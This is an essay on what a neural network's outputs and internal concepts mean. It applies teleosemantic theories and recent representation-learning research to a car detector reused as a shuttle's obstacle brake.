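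The standard test case for theories of function is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, whether it's a fly or a rolling pellet. The pellet fools the frog if the frog's visual state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these is the right meaning. If the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were always flies, snapping at such things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies.

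Fodor's critics reply that selection depends on which property made the difference. Hearts, for example, were selected because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply helps less with the frog, because being nourishing and being small, dark and moving both made a difference. The frog's ancestors got nourishment by detecting small, dark, moving things. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has found a convincing answer to Fodor's objection.

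The parking counter's history also doesn't settle what its output means. Nearly every car that the annotators marked was in working order, looked intact and belonged to a customer. The shell fits none of these descriptions, so the network was right not to report it, whichever one "car" means. A car with a perfect body and no engine would distinguish the first two meanings. The network would surely report it, which would be a mistake if the output means "working car" but not if it means "intact-looking car".

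### Millikan and the consumer

Ruth Millikan looked for the answer in the output's consumer. Her argument, applied to the two uses of the network, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An output's content is the condition that had to hold, on past occasions, for the consumer to do its job by relying on the output.
2. Different consumers succeed under different conditions. The car park's counting program succeeds when the output coincides with a customer's car, and the brake succeeds when it coincides with an obstacle.
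3. So the same output can have different contents for different consumers.

In the frog, the consumer of the visual state is the system that catches prey. That system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the visual state means "frog food" and is mistaken when the pellet causes it. Millikan applied the same reasoning to signals between animals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover, and the slap means danger because diving helped them only when there was danger. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau likewise derives the content of a monkey's call from how other monkeys respond to it.

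An output can have meaning without being reliable, as long as it matches its condition often enough for the consumer to benefit. A braking system with a very low threshold may raise far more false alarms than correct ones, yet its output can still mean "obstacle".

When the detector is silent, the shuttle drives on, which is safe only if the road is clear. On Millikan's theory, the silence therefore means that the road is clear, so it is false when the shell is in front of the shuttle. An identical copy of the network in the car park could be silent about a similar shell and be correct. If one network fed both the brake and the counting program, the same silence would be false for the brake and true for the counting program.

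But the first premise refers to past occasions, and on the shuttle's first day the brake has never done its job by relying on this network. If the brake is a standard model that has long worked with other detectors through the same connection, that history might give the network's silence its new meaning immediately. Otherwise the old content may persist for a while. Some philosophers tie a trait's function to recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying. By analogy, the network's content would shift as the shuttle company kept or replaced units according to how well they helped the brakes. Connecting a new consumer isn't enough to change the meaning unless the consumer already has such a history or acquires one.

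Another objection is that a consumer's success depends on too many conditions. A frog gains nothing from a fly that infects it with a disease, so perhaps its visual state means "food that is not infected". Similarly, a brake works only if the road isn't icy, but "obstacle on a road without ice" seems the wrong meaning. Millikan answers a related worry about constants such as gravity and oxygen by limiting content to conditions that vary with the signal according to a rule. This excludes gravity, but it is less clear how it applies to ice, which comes and goes.

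### Neander and the producer

Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's theory with imaginary creatures called the kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see red things. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive. The state helps the kimu only because it leads them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski found this hard to believe. If somebody planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it, and they might never have seen a snorf and might be unable to recognise one. Millikan accepts the conclusion and separates what a state represents from what causes it.

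The shuttle raises the same difficulty. Its network doesn't respond to shells, but it also doesn't respond to walls, fallen trees or pedestrians. If the lack of a response means that the road is clear, the network is wrong about all of them, even though nobody trained it to respond to anything but cars.

Karen Neander's theory avoids this by looking at the producer, the system that generates the signal. In her view, a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected for responding to, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that the system never had. The frog's visual system can't detect nutrition, so its state means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet. Likewise, the kimu's state means "red".

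Neander also has an answer to the distance problem, given as a second condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose selection favoured a system for responding both to a distant thing and to a nearer signal of it. The system's state represents the distant thing if responding to the signal was a means of responding to the thing, and not the reverse. A car detector responds to pixel patterns as a means of responding to cars, not the reverse, so its output is about cars.

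Training adjusted the parking network to respond to customers' cars and not to any wrecks that appeared in the images. The network was therefore correct not to respond to the shell. Connecting it to a brake doesn't change how it was trained, so it doesn't change what its output means. The engineers made the mistake when they treated information about customers' cars as information about obstacles.

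The painted sedan is harder for this theory. A network trained without paintings of cars never learned to distinguish them from real cars, so its output may mean only "something that looks like an intact car", which is true of the painting. Neander accepts the corresponding result for the frog and the pellet. Her theory still allows for error, since a frog with certain brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. A network that reported a car because of a faulty camera cable would likewise be mistaken. But most people who buy a car detector would say that it is also mistaken when it reports a car in response to a painting.

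Neander argues, in part, that vision scientists need her kind of content because they explain how a brain picks out visible features before anything hidden. An engineer who wants to know why the network ignored the shell needs a description of what it learned to respond to. An accident investigator who wants to know why the shuttle kept going has more use for Millikan's description, in which the brake received a false all-clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that different descriptions of content suit different explanatory purposes. If so, the output's meaning depends on what somebody is trying to explain. The philosopher Frances Egan was more pessimistic. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that neither informational nor function-based theories yield content as precise as people assume mental representations to have.

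### What makes it a stop sign detector?

We could look at how words get their meanings instead of at causes and consumers. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) begins with an imaginary network that gives a bank customer called Lucie a score of 550, which the bank says measures her creditworthiness. But with other training data, the same program could have learned to judge political affiliation or favourite films, and nothing in its arithmetic is labelled "credit". Cappelen and Dever conclude that the number's meaning must depend on factors outside the network.

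They draw on a philosophical tradition that explains human language in a similar way. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to the naming, even if later speakers know very little about the person. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge added that ordinary speakers rely on experts. We can use "arthritis" for a disease of the joints without knowing exactly what it covers, because doctors know.

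On this approach, the network's "car" could get its meaning from the annotators' word. If they used the word in its ordinary sense, and that sense includes burnt-out cars, the detector was wrong not to report this one, and would have been wrong in the car park too. If the operator had given "car" its own meaning for the project, such as "customer's car", the detector was right not to report it. Deferring to experts doesn't obviously help, because American fuel-economy regulators and insurers disagree even about how to classify minivans.

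An engineer might prefer to treat the output as evidence and not ask what it means. If the network doesn't report a car, that is good evidence that no customer's car is present but poor evidence that the road is clear. This is enough to show that nobody should have connected the network to a brake. Cappelen and Dever discuss this view using a detector whose light blinks for photographs of stop signs. They object that we have no right to call it a stop sign detector, because all we know is that it responds to some very complicated property of images that most of the training photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked.

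The property a detector responds to can differ from being a stop sign. A few pieces of coloured tape, or pixel changes that no person would notice, can make an image classifier fail. Two networks trained on the same photographs can also disagree about new ones, which shows that they respond to different properties. Calling the failures misclassifications assumes that the detector is supposed to find stop signs.

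Cappelen and Dever say their argument against the evidence view isn't conclusive. An engineer could reply that tests on new photographs from the same car park would give some reason to trust the network there. Those tests would give much less reason to trust it on a road. The evidence view therefore works best when the detector stays in the setting where it was tested, but the shuttle company moved it elsewhere. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full account of what counts as reliable evidence would be much like a theory of content.

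### The verdicts on the shell

| Theory | What fixes the content | Was the silence mistaken? | Which task does it tie content to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| crude causal theory | whatever causes the output | no, because wrecks never cause it | neither |
| Dretske's indicator theory | what selection recruited the output to indicate | no, if the network met his strict standard | training task |
| glider method | the usual cause of patterns in the training data | probably not, because a shell is unusual | neither |
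| Millikan's consumer theory | what the consumer needed in order to succeed | yes, once the brake has a relevant history | present task |
| Neander's producer theory | what selection favoured the network for responding to | no | training task |
| inherited word meaning | the history and social use of the word "car" | yes in the ordinary sense, no in the operator's | neither, unless the operator redefined the word |

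Only Millikan's theory allows the verdict to change because the engineers connected a different consumer. She and Neander can both accept that the network did what its training had prepared it to do and that the brake needed something else. They disagree about whether the mistake was the network's output or the engineers' use of it.

The training task also supports task-dependent categories less than the table may suggest. In Neander's theory, content depends on what training selected the network to detect. An operator who wants to count customers could train a network to detect cars in the ordinary sense. Counting customers would then explain why the network exists, but it would not set the boundary of the network's category.

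### Learning "car" from words

The annotators' boxes connected the parking network to particular cars. A language model trained only on text has no such connection, though it can answer questions about cars at length. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière examined whether the vectors inside such a model, the lists of numbers it computes with, can be about anything in the world. They discussed a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and begins to send replies. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus has never come across a coconut, so the word "coconut" may seem to mean nothing when the octopus sends it.

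Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguished five things that people call grounding. The relevant one here is referential grounding, the link between a representation and a thing in the world. The other four link a representation to sensory states, to other words, to the understanding of a conversation partner or to a store of knowledge. In their view, none of these four is enough by itself to connect a representation to the world.

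This is why they don't think adding pictures necessarily solves the problem. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a network trained to predict these recordings. Its word for a football would have rich links to sights, sounds and kicking movements. But the network would still be learning from records of people's contact with the world, just as a language model does.

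Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that a text-only model can still meet the two main requirements of the theories of content, which are a connection that carries information about the world and a history that gives the model's states a function. The connection can run through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned the word from others. The function is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed to the later stage of training, when people rate the model's answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing statements that match the world, and it misrepresents when its statements don't match.

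The parking case shows a weakness in this approach. Suppose the model answers that a car is blocking the lane when the object is a burnt-out shell. A rater can't reward or penalise the answer for its truth without deciding whether the shell is a car. The model therefore learns where the raters draw the line, which may depend on their own purposes. Raters also reward answers that are convincing but false, so the disjunction problem returns as "true or convincing".

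Several responses rely on the history of words instead, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes two of them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in a language model's input already have a history of referring to things, so the input isn't just a series of bare marks. In 2025 Koch applied Kripke's chains to language models and argued that at least names and certain general terms can keep their reference when a model uses them. This would give a model's "car" the community's meaning without ratings or a camera.

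Rhee agrees that models can inherit reference but thinks a chain of past uses doesn't explain enough, such as how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas in a given sentence. He prefers to speak of a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections that people associate with an expression. In his account, training turns traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations, and context determines which parts become active. He claims only that language models have a derivative kind of reference, without human understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

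Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since their 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, language models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. When a model's answer can trigger a brake, the braking system is a consumer of that answer in Millikan's sense, and this use can add to whatever meaning the model inherited from text.

The shuttle company might well have avoided the crash if it had bought a network trained on captioned photographs. People who photograph a burnt-out shell tend to caption it "burnt-out car", so such a network would probably have reported a car. But people also write "car" under pictures of toys and murals. If Rhee is right about profiles, asking the network to count the customers' cars could activate different parts of what it learned than asking it to list the cars blocking the road. It could then correctly leave the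 shell out of the count and include it in the list.

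## Does the training objective change the concept inside a network?

A network trained on captions and a network trained on parking labels could learn from the same photographs and still give different outputs for the burnt-out shell of a car. It is less clear whether they would also differ internally. They might share one concept of a car, meaning whatever in the network sorts cars from other things, and differ only in the final step that produces the output. Researchers can test this by keeping the images and architecture the same, changing what the network has to predict, and comparing the resulting representations.

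### Eight classes instead of a thousand

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 categories with sets of 2 to 64 much broader ones and trained a new network on each set.

The researchers made most of the broad classes automatically. They passed every photograph through an already trained network, such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and recorded the list of numbers it produced. They then found the direction in which these lists varied most, called the first principal component, and split the photographs into two classes at the median. Splitting along the second component at its median gave four classes, and doing the same with the third gave eight. With CLIP, the first component separates natural things from manufactured ones.

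The new networks started from random weights and were trained only on the photographs and class labels. A label with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits, and one with 1,000 carries at most about 10. Within each architecture, only the size of the final layer changed with the number of classes.

To compare networks with brains, Mehta and Bonner measured how differently each system responds to the two images in every pair, then checked whether both systems rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose a network's difference scores are 0.2 for a sedan and a van, 0.8 for the van and a dog, and 0.9 for the sedan and the dog, while the brain's scores for the same pairs are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The similarity score is 1 because the order is the same, even though the numbers differ. This method doesn't require matching individual network units with individual neurons.

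The brain data were electrode recordings from two macaques and scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. The behavioural data were about 4.7 million judgements in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. The researchers chose the best layer of each network using one set of images and reported that layer's score on another.

Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to high-level visual cortex, in both humans and macaques, as the 1,000-class network, and they matched the odd-one-out judgements clearly better. The network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP also matched these judgements better than any ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The general pattern held for three more modern architectures.

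The brain result depends somewhat on the measure. When Mehta and Bonner fitted weights to predict brain responses from a network's activity, the eight-class networks came close to the 1,000-class network, but matching it took 32 classes. Fitting weights can compensate for a representation that has the right information in the wrong proportions, so some of the advantage of coarse labels probably comes from better proportions.

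Coarse training also reorganised the representation. In one comparison, Mehta and Bonner derived four classes from AlexNet and trained a new network on them. When they plotted photographs along AlexNet's two main directions of variation, the four classes overlapped, but in the new network they lay apart. This is unsurprising, because the new network had learned to separate them. In a better test, they reduced the 1,000-class representation to its leading components to see whether the coarse network had merely lost some detail. The reduced representation was still less similar to the human data than the coarse network's was. The coarse labels had therefore changed which differences between images were large, in addition to any effect on which differences remained.

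### Where the broad classes came from

Not every set of broad classes worked. Mehta and Bonner repeated the procedure with the raw pixels of shrunken photographs instead of a trained network's output, so the classes reflected features such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes resembled high-level visual cortex less than a network with random weights did.

Many networks rescale their activity using running averages that training normally sets, so researchers have to decide how to set these averages in an untrained network. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) reports that this decision can change the outcome when trained and untrained networks are compared on V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Mehta and Bonner recalculated the averages in the same way for both kinds of network, and their result about pixel labels also holds in higher areas,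 where training matters more.

Most of the successful classes came from networks that had already been trained, AlexNet on ImageNet's 1,000 human categories and CLIP on millions of captions. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the number of bits in a label does not measure the knowledge used to draw the boundary. A 3-bit label can convey a distinction that another network needed a million photographs to learn.

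Other classes in the study came from human knowledge instead of a pretrained network. One set combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on the resulting eight classes matched the 1,000-class network on the human brain data and exceeded it on the odd-one-out judgements. Networks trained on classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, needed 10 classes to exceed the 1,000-class network on the judgements and 57 to exceed it on the brain data. Having a small number of classes is therefore not enough by itself.

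Changing only the labels reorganised the representation, and badly chosen labels made it worse than random, which supports the view that tasks shape concepts. But many different ways of dividing up the photographs seem to lead to the same broad groups, which supports the idea of natural categories. Labels from CLIP, AlexNet and DINOv3 led to broadly similar results, even though DINOv3 had learned without category labels. The eight-class network also put vehicles in a recognisable group, separate from animals and food, although it had no "vehicle" class and had not trained on the pictures used in this test.

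The experiment provides much less evidence about where "car" ends, because the handmade set puts a sedan, a delivery van and a bridge in the same class of large, artificial, outdoor things. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising finer categories requires further learning. Similarity to human judgements is also a questionable standard for some detectors, since people may judge a painting of a sedan to be more like a real sedan than a braking system should.

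### Naming an image or rebuilding it

A more drastic change is to remove the classes altogether. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three standard image collections: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include automobiles and trucks. Every network had the same kind of encoder, with four convolutional layers. Some networks passed the encoder's output to a classifier trained to name the category, while the others passed it to a decoder trained to rebuild the original pixels.

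The encoders trained for classification placed images of the same category close together. On CIFAR-10 they also placed the vehicles near one another and away from the animals, although the labels contained no information about which categories were similar. The encoders trained for reconstruction produced no comparable clusters. They still grouped the digits and the clothing modestly, probably because items in each of those categories look alike.

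A network trained to rebuild an image's pixels must record a car's colour and the direction it faces, because an error in either changes many pixels. It gains nothing from representing a white sedan and a black one similarly. When a network is trained to name the category instead, colour and direction are mostly unhelpful, and training pushes its representations of the two sedans together.

Pandolfo and colleagues judged the clusters from plots that reduce each representation to a single dimension, which can hide groups or exaggerate them. A lack of clusters doesn't show that information is missing. An encoder that can rebuild a picture of a truck must have kept much of what makes it look like a truck, though perhaps in a form that a simple program can't easily use. The results also don't show that clusters require labels, since DINO groups photographs by category after learning only to match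 crops.

### Features that the labels don't need

Clusters reveal only the largest differences in a representation. To look for smaller ones, researchers freeze the network and train a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict a property of the image from the network's activity. If the model succeeds on new images, researchers call the property decodable.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used this method on artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of the three properties, then tried to decode all three from the upper layers. Before training, all three could be decoded better than chance, and colour could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the labelled property easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect, and made the other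 two harder to decode without removing them. By analogy, a detector trained to find cars of every colour might still retain some information that helps to pick out the red ones.

In another experiment, two properties always occurred together, so a network could get every label right by using either. Networks that could use colour or shape represented mainly colour, and those that could use shape or texture represented mainly shape. In each case, the dominant property had been easier to decode from the untrained network. The other property sometimes became harder to decode after training than before.

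Suppose every car in a detector's training images has both a car's outline and shiny paint. A detector could fit the labels using either feature, but the burnt-out shell has only the outline. If Hermann and Lampinen's results carry over, whether the detector counts the shell as a car will depend largely on which feature is easier to extract from the untrained network. Neither the task nor the way cars differ from other things in the world settles this.

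A network can even rely more on an easily extracted feature than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of zeros and ones, where a hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied more on an easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the opposite of what an engineer would have predicted from the task and the training data alone.

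A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, examined networks that had learned everything their labels required. One network learned to report perfectly both the value of a single digit in a string and whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature (the single digit's value) accounted for far more of the variation than the hard one (whether the sum was odd). A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. Teaching the network the hard feature first reduced this difference in variation but did not eliminate it.

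The brain comparisons and cluster plots warrant caution because both are most sensitive to whatever varies most in a representation. A network could accurately distinguish sedans from vans and rely on that distinction, even if a plot of its activity separated only vehicles from animals.

### A network that learned only distance

Stronger evidence for a shared concept comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They used a 3D graphics engine to generate images of objects from 117 categories in random positions and poses. They then trained networks with the same architecture to predict different targets, such as an object's category, rotation, position in the image or distance from the camera.

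The early and middle layers of these networks were very similar whatever the training target. They often differed no more than the same layers in two networks trained on the same target from different random starting weights. The representations diverged in the last few layers, most of all in the networks that estimated rotation. A network trained only to estimate distance, a single number, scored 0.399 for similarity to primate visual areas, and a network trained on all the targets together scored 0.411.

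Xie and colleagues suspected that the variety in the images was partly responsible. They trained networks to estimate distance, position or rotation, some on images with little variety in category and others on images with the full range. Category was easier to decode from the middle layers of the networks trained on the full range, even though none of the networks had received category labels. It seems that a network can learn something about an object's category while training only on spatial tasks.

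This appears to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training suppresses what the labels don't need, but the two results come from different layers and different comparisons. Hermann and Lampinen decoded features from upper layers and compared the results with an untrained network. Xie and colleagues found the clearest gains in middle layers, compared with networks trained on less varied images. Their category networks showed both effects. With more variety in position, the middle layers represented position better, while the last two layers became less sensitive to it. A detector could therefore have much the same middle layers as a network with another task and still draw its boundary differently near the output.

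Networks built for practical use can also keep information they don't need. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that linear decoders could recover gender, camera viewpoint and the source dataset from networks that recognise people by their bodies. Gender could help to identify someone, but the viewpoint shouldn't. The better networks seemed to keep more of this extra information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network becomes good at a task by discarding everything else.

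Many driving systems now learn to steer directly from camera images, without a separate car detector. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the middle layers of such a network might distinguish vans from sedans even if nobody had labelled either. That is only a guess, because each of their images showed one object against a random background, while a busy street contains many things at once. Even if "van" could be decoded from the network, its steering might not depend on the distinction. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activity that distinguishes vans from sedans and see whether the steering changed.

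### A unit for windows above wheels

Researchers can also study a network one unit at a time. A unit is a component that computes one number at each position in the image. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traces how units connect in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. One unit responds to cars. Its main inputs come from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows in the upper part of its field of view increase its activity, as do wheels in the lower part.

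ImageNet's 1,000 categories include sports cars, convertibles, minivans and pickups, but not "car" itself. The unit therefore corresponds to a broader category than any the labels required, presumably because it helps the network recognize several narrower ones. This supports the idea that a network can learn something like "car" without a label for it.

This unit's connections suggest a category slightly different from "car", something like "windows above wheels". A painted sedan and a delivery van both have windows above wheels, but a burnt-out shell has no glass and may have no tyres. If the unit detects this category, it responds to five of the six objects in the first section's table, all but the shell. None of the three tasks in that table needs exactly this category.

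In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the information about cars spread over several units that respond mainly to dogs. They call this superposition. Suppose unit A responds to dogs and cars, and unit B responds only to dogs. A later layer can subtract B's activity from A's, leaving a signal for cars. Sharing units lets a network represent more features than it has units, and causes little confusion as long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place.

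Another unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nobody has a use for a category of just those two things, so it would be odd to conclude that the network has a concept of "cat face or car front". Later layers can distinguish the two by combining this unit's response with those of other units. A single unit's response is therefore poor evidence of what the network treats as one kind of thing. A pattern of activity across many units, together with the way later layers use it, is a better candidate for a car concept.

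Researchers have tried to find such patterns automatically with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The features it finds can depend on its size, which makes them a less reliable guide to the network's own concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in language models, larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed, and that some of the larger ones' features could be broken down further. If the same is true of vision networks, a small autoencoder might find one feature for cars, while a larger one might find separate features for sedans and vans in the same network.

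## Do systems that serve many tasks converge on one concept?

The strongest case against task dependence is that each new task rules out more ways of representing vehicles. A program that only counts parked cars can ignore whatever doesn't affect the count, but a system that has to brake, park, predict traffic, sort photographs and answer an insurer's questions can ignore much less. Few representations are good enough for all of these tasks. If those few match how vehicles really are, two general systems will end up with the same concept of a car even if their tasks differ.

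Part of this argument holds, because adding tasks can only add distinctions to a sufficient state. It is less clear that the systems would then share a category and not just a set of distinctions.

### Seeing what pays

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds almost the opposite view about animals. According to his interface theory of perception, evolution has given us perceptions that are useful but don't resemble the world, much as a folder on a computer screen is useful without showing where the files are on the disk. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty water. A pool that is too fresh and a pool that is too salty can be equally bad for the eggs. If the frog has only a few sensations, it does best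 to have the same one for both pools, because telling them apart would use up a sensation on a difference that never affects its eggs.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, support the theory with a theorem about two strategies. In their example, an animal chooses between foods that it can recognise only by two sensations, A and B:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of causing A | Chance of causing B | Benefit |
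|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare and rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| common, slightly better | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| common, slightly worse | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

An animal using the Truth strategy guesses the most probable food behind each sensation. Its best guess is the slightly better common food for A and the slightly worse one for B, so it chooses A and gets an average benefit of 5. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy averages the benefit over every food that could have caused each sensation. It chooses B, because the rich food usually causes B, and gets an average of 6.6.

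The theorem covers any benefits and frequencies of the foods. If an animal has *n* possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction in a very large population, is at least (*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1). This lower bound is 1/3 for four sensations and 0.98 for 101. The exact figures are open to doubt because the proof calculates how often the two strategies would pick the same option as if their choices were unrelated. Both choices depend on the same benefits, so they should match more often than that.

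A more serious limitation is that both animals have the same sensations, so the theorem doesn't compare an accurate way of perceiving with an inaccurate one. Fitness-only even uses more of the information those sensations carry about the world, since it considers the probability of every food, while Truth considers only the most probable one. A braking system that ignored a shape in fog because it was probably not a car would make the same mistake as Truth. The example supports weighing probabilities by their consequences, but it only weakly supports having concepts that don't match the world. Prakash and colleagues would disagree, since they say they described both strategies as inferences about the world only so that the two could compete, and they consider that description of perception misguided.

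### Two thousand tasks and two colours

Hoffman and Singh (2012) stressed that fitness depends on the world, the organism, its state and the type of action. Berke and colleagues used the same fact against interface theory. If the frog also hunts fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, it then needs to distinguish fresh pools from salty ones.

They tested this idea by simulating evolution. In each simulated world, a resource came in whole-number quantities from 1 to 11, and each animal saw every quantity as either red or green. A task assigned a payoff to each quantity, usually with a peak somewhere along the scale. The animal knew which task it faced, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and chose a resource of that colour. It could change its choice from task to task, but not the colours it saw. A population of 1,000 animals went through 100 rounds per generation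 for 1,500 generations. Animals with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colours with occasional mutations.

Berke and colleagues called an animal's vision veridical, or true to the world, if the colour changed at most once along the scale, so that all the red quantities were smaller than all the green ones or the reverse. Only about 1% of the possible colourings meet this condition. With one task, a veridical colouring ended up the most common in 8% of simulations. That share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

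The variety of the tasks mattered as well as their number. In separate simulations with only two tasks, veridical colourings won every time when the tasks' payoffs overlapped by about 10%, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half. Veridical colourings usually lost when the two tasks were nearly identical. The payoffs in these simulations had flatter peaks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for 2,000 tasks. Still, a general system may not need thousands of tasks to benefit from accurate perception if its tasks differ enough.

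The result depends on three conditions. Perception must stay the same when the goal changes, and whether this is true of people is disputed. Similar quantities must have similar payoffs, or there is no reason to see them alike. And the tasks must outnumber the dimensions along which the animal can perceive, because otherwise a separate dimension could evolve for each task. The last condition makes the result hard to apply to neural networks, which may have thousands of units and only a few dozen tasks.

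Research on the senses also casts some doubt on convergence. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, a paper on how people and animals encode what they sense, questions whether it is reasonable for a system with limited resources to aim for accuracy regardless of its goals.

### The mix of tasks still moves the cut

Even if varied tasks favour veridical perception, that still leaves ten possible places for the boundary between red and green in these simulations. Veridicality rules out colourings that jump back and forth between the two colours, but an animal that switches from red to green after quantity 2 is as veridical as one that switches after quantity 5.

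With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the animals switched colours as near the middle of the scale as possible. The payoff peaks were spread evenly along the scale, so a boundary in the middle was useful for the widest range of tasks. If most of the tasks had concerned small quantities, the best boundary would probably have been lower. The tasks made the category a single unbroken stretch of the scale, as a believer in natural categories would expect, but where it ended depended on how the tasks were distributed.

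Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* gives a mathematical account of both effects. He proves that a fixed representation serving many tasks makes no avoidable errors if and only if it is a sufficient state for them. He calls this ecological veridicality, meaning accuracy relative to a set of tasks. Hoffman's theory describes the case of a single task. Full accuracy is possible only if the tasks separate every state of the world and the system has enough percepts to represent them all. The animals in Berke and colleagues' simulations had two percepts for 11 quantities, so even the best of them saw only a coarse version of the world.

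When there are too few percepts, Dalla Riva's formula gives the cost of merging two kinds of thing. If they make up shares π₁ and π₂ of everything the system meets, the cost is

π₁π₂ / (π₁ + π₂) × σ²,

where σ² is the average squared difference between the tasks' answers for the two kinds. Frequent or important tasks count more in this average.

Suppose 60% of the vehicles in a car park are hatchbacks, 20% are people carriers and 20% are vans, and the detector has only two labels. One task is to identify vehicles that pay the commercial rate, which only vans do. The other is to identify vehicles that fit a small bay, which only hatchbacks do. The commercial-rate task has weight *q* and the small-bay task has weight 1 − *q*. Merging people carriers with hatchbacks then gives a loss of 0.15 × (1 − *q*), because only the small-bay task separates them. Merging people carriers with vans gives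 a loss of 0.10 × *q*.

The detector should group people carriers with hatchbacks when *q* is above 0.6 and with vans when it is below 0.6. At 0.6, the two groupings are equally good. Two car parks with the same vehicles, the same pair of tasks and equally good detectors could therefore have different categories because small bays matter more at one of them. A detector with three labels would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which of the three to call "car".

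A system may lose some distinctions even when it has enough capacity to represent them all. Dalla Riva ran simulations with 11 percepts for 11 states and six families of tasks, each with the same number of tasks per generation. In the family where the tasks clearly separated every pair of states, about 65% of the population came to distinguish all 11. In another family, about 15% did. In the remaining four, the share stayed near zero because some distinctions mattered so little that mutations removed them faster than selection could restore them. Similarly, a general system might never learn to distinguish a small van from a people carrier if its tasks rarely depend on the difference.

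### What an agent's choices reveal

Simulated animals are very simple, but there are also theorems about capable agents. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps its losses small under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies how changing one thing would affect others, as well as which things tend to occur together. If the agent makes the best possible decision after every change, the model is exact. The proof assumes that the agent's decisions don't alter the conditions that determine the payoff, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to plan several steps ahead.

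In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues study an agent that is given many goals, which may require many steps. The agent moves between a finite number of states, can observe which state it is in, and can eventually reach any state from any other. It counts as general if, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices alone, a researcher can recover the approximate probability that an action taken in one state leads to another.

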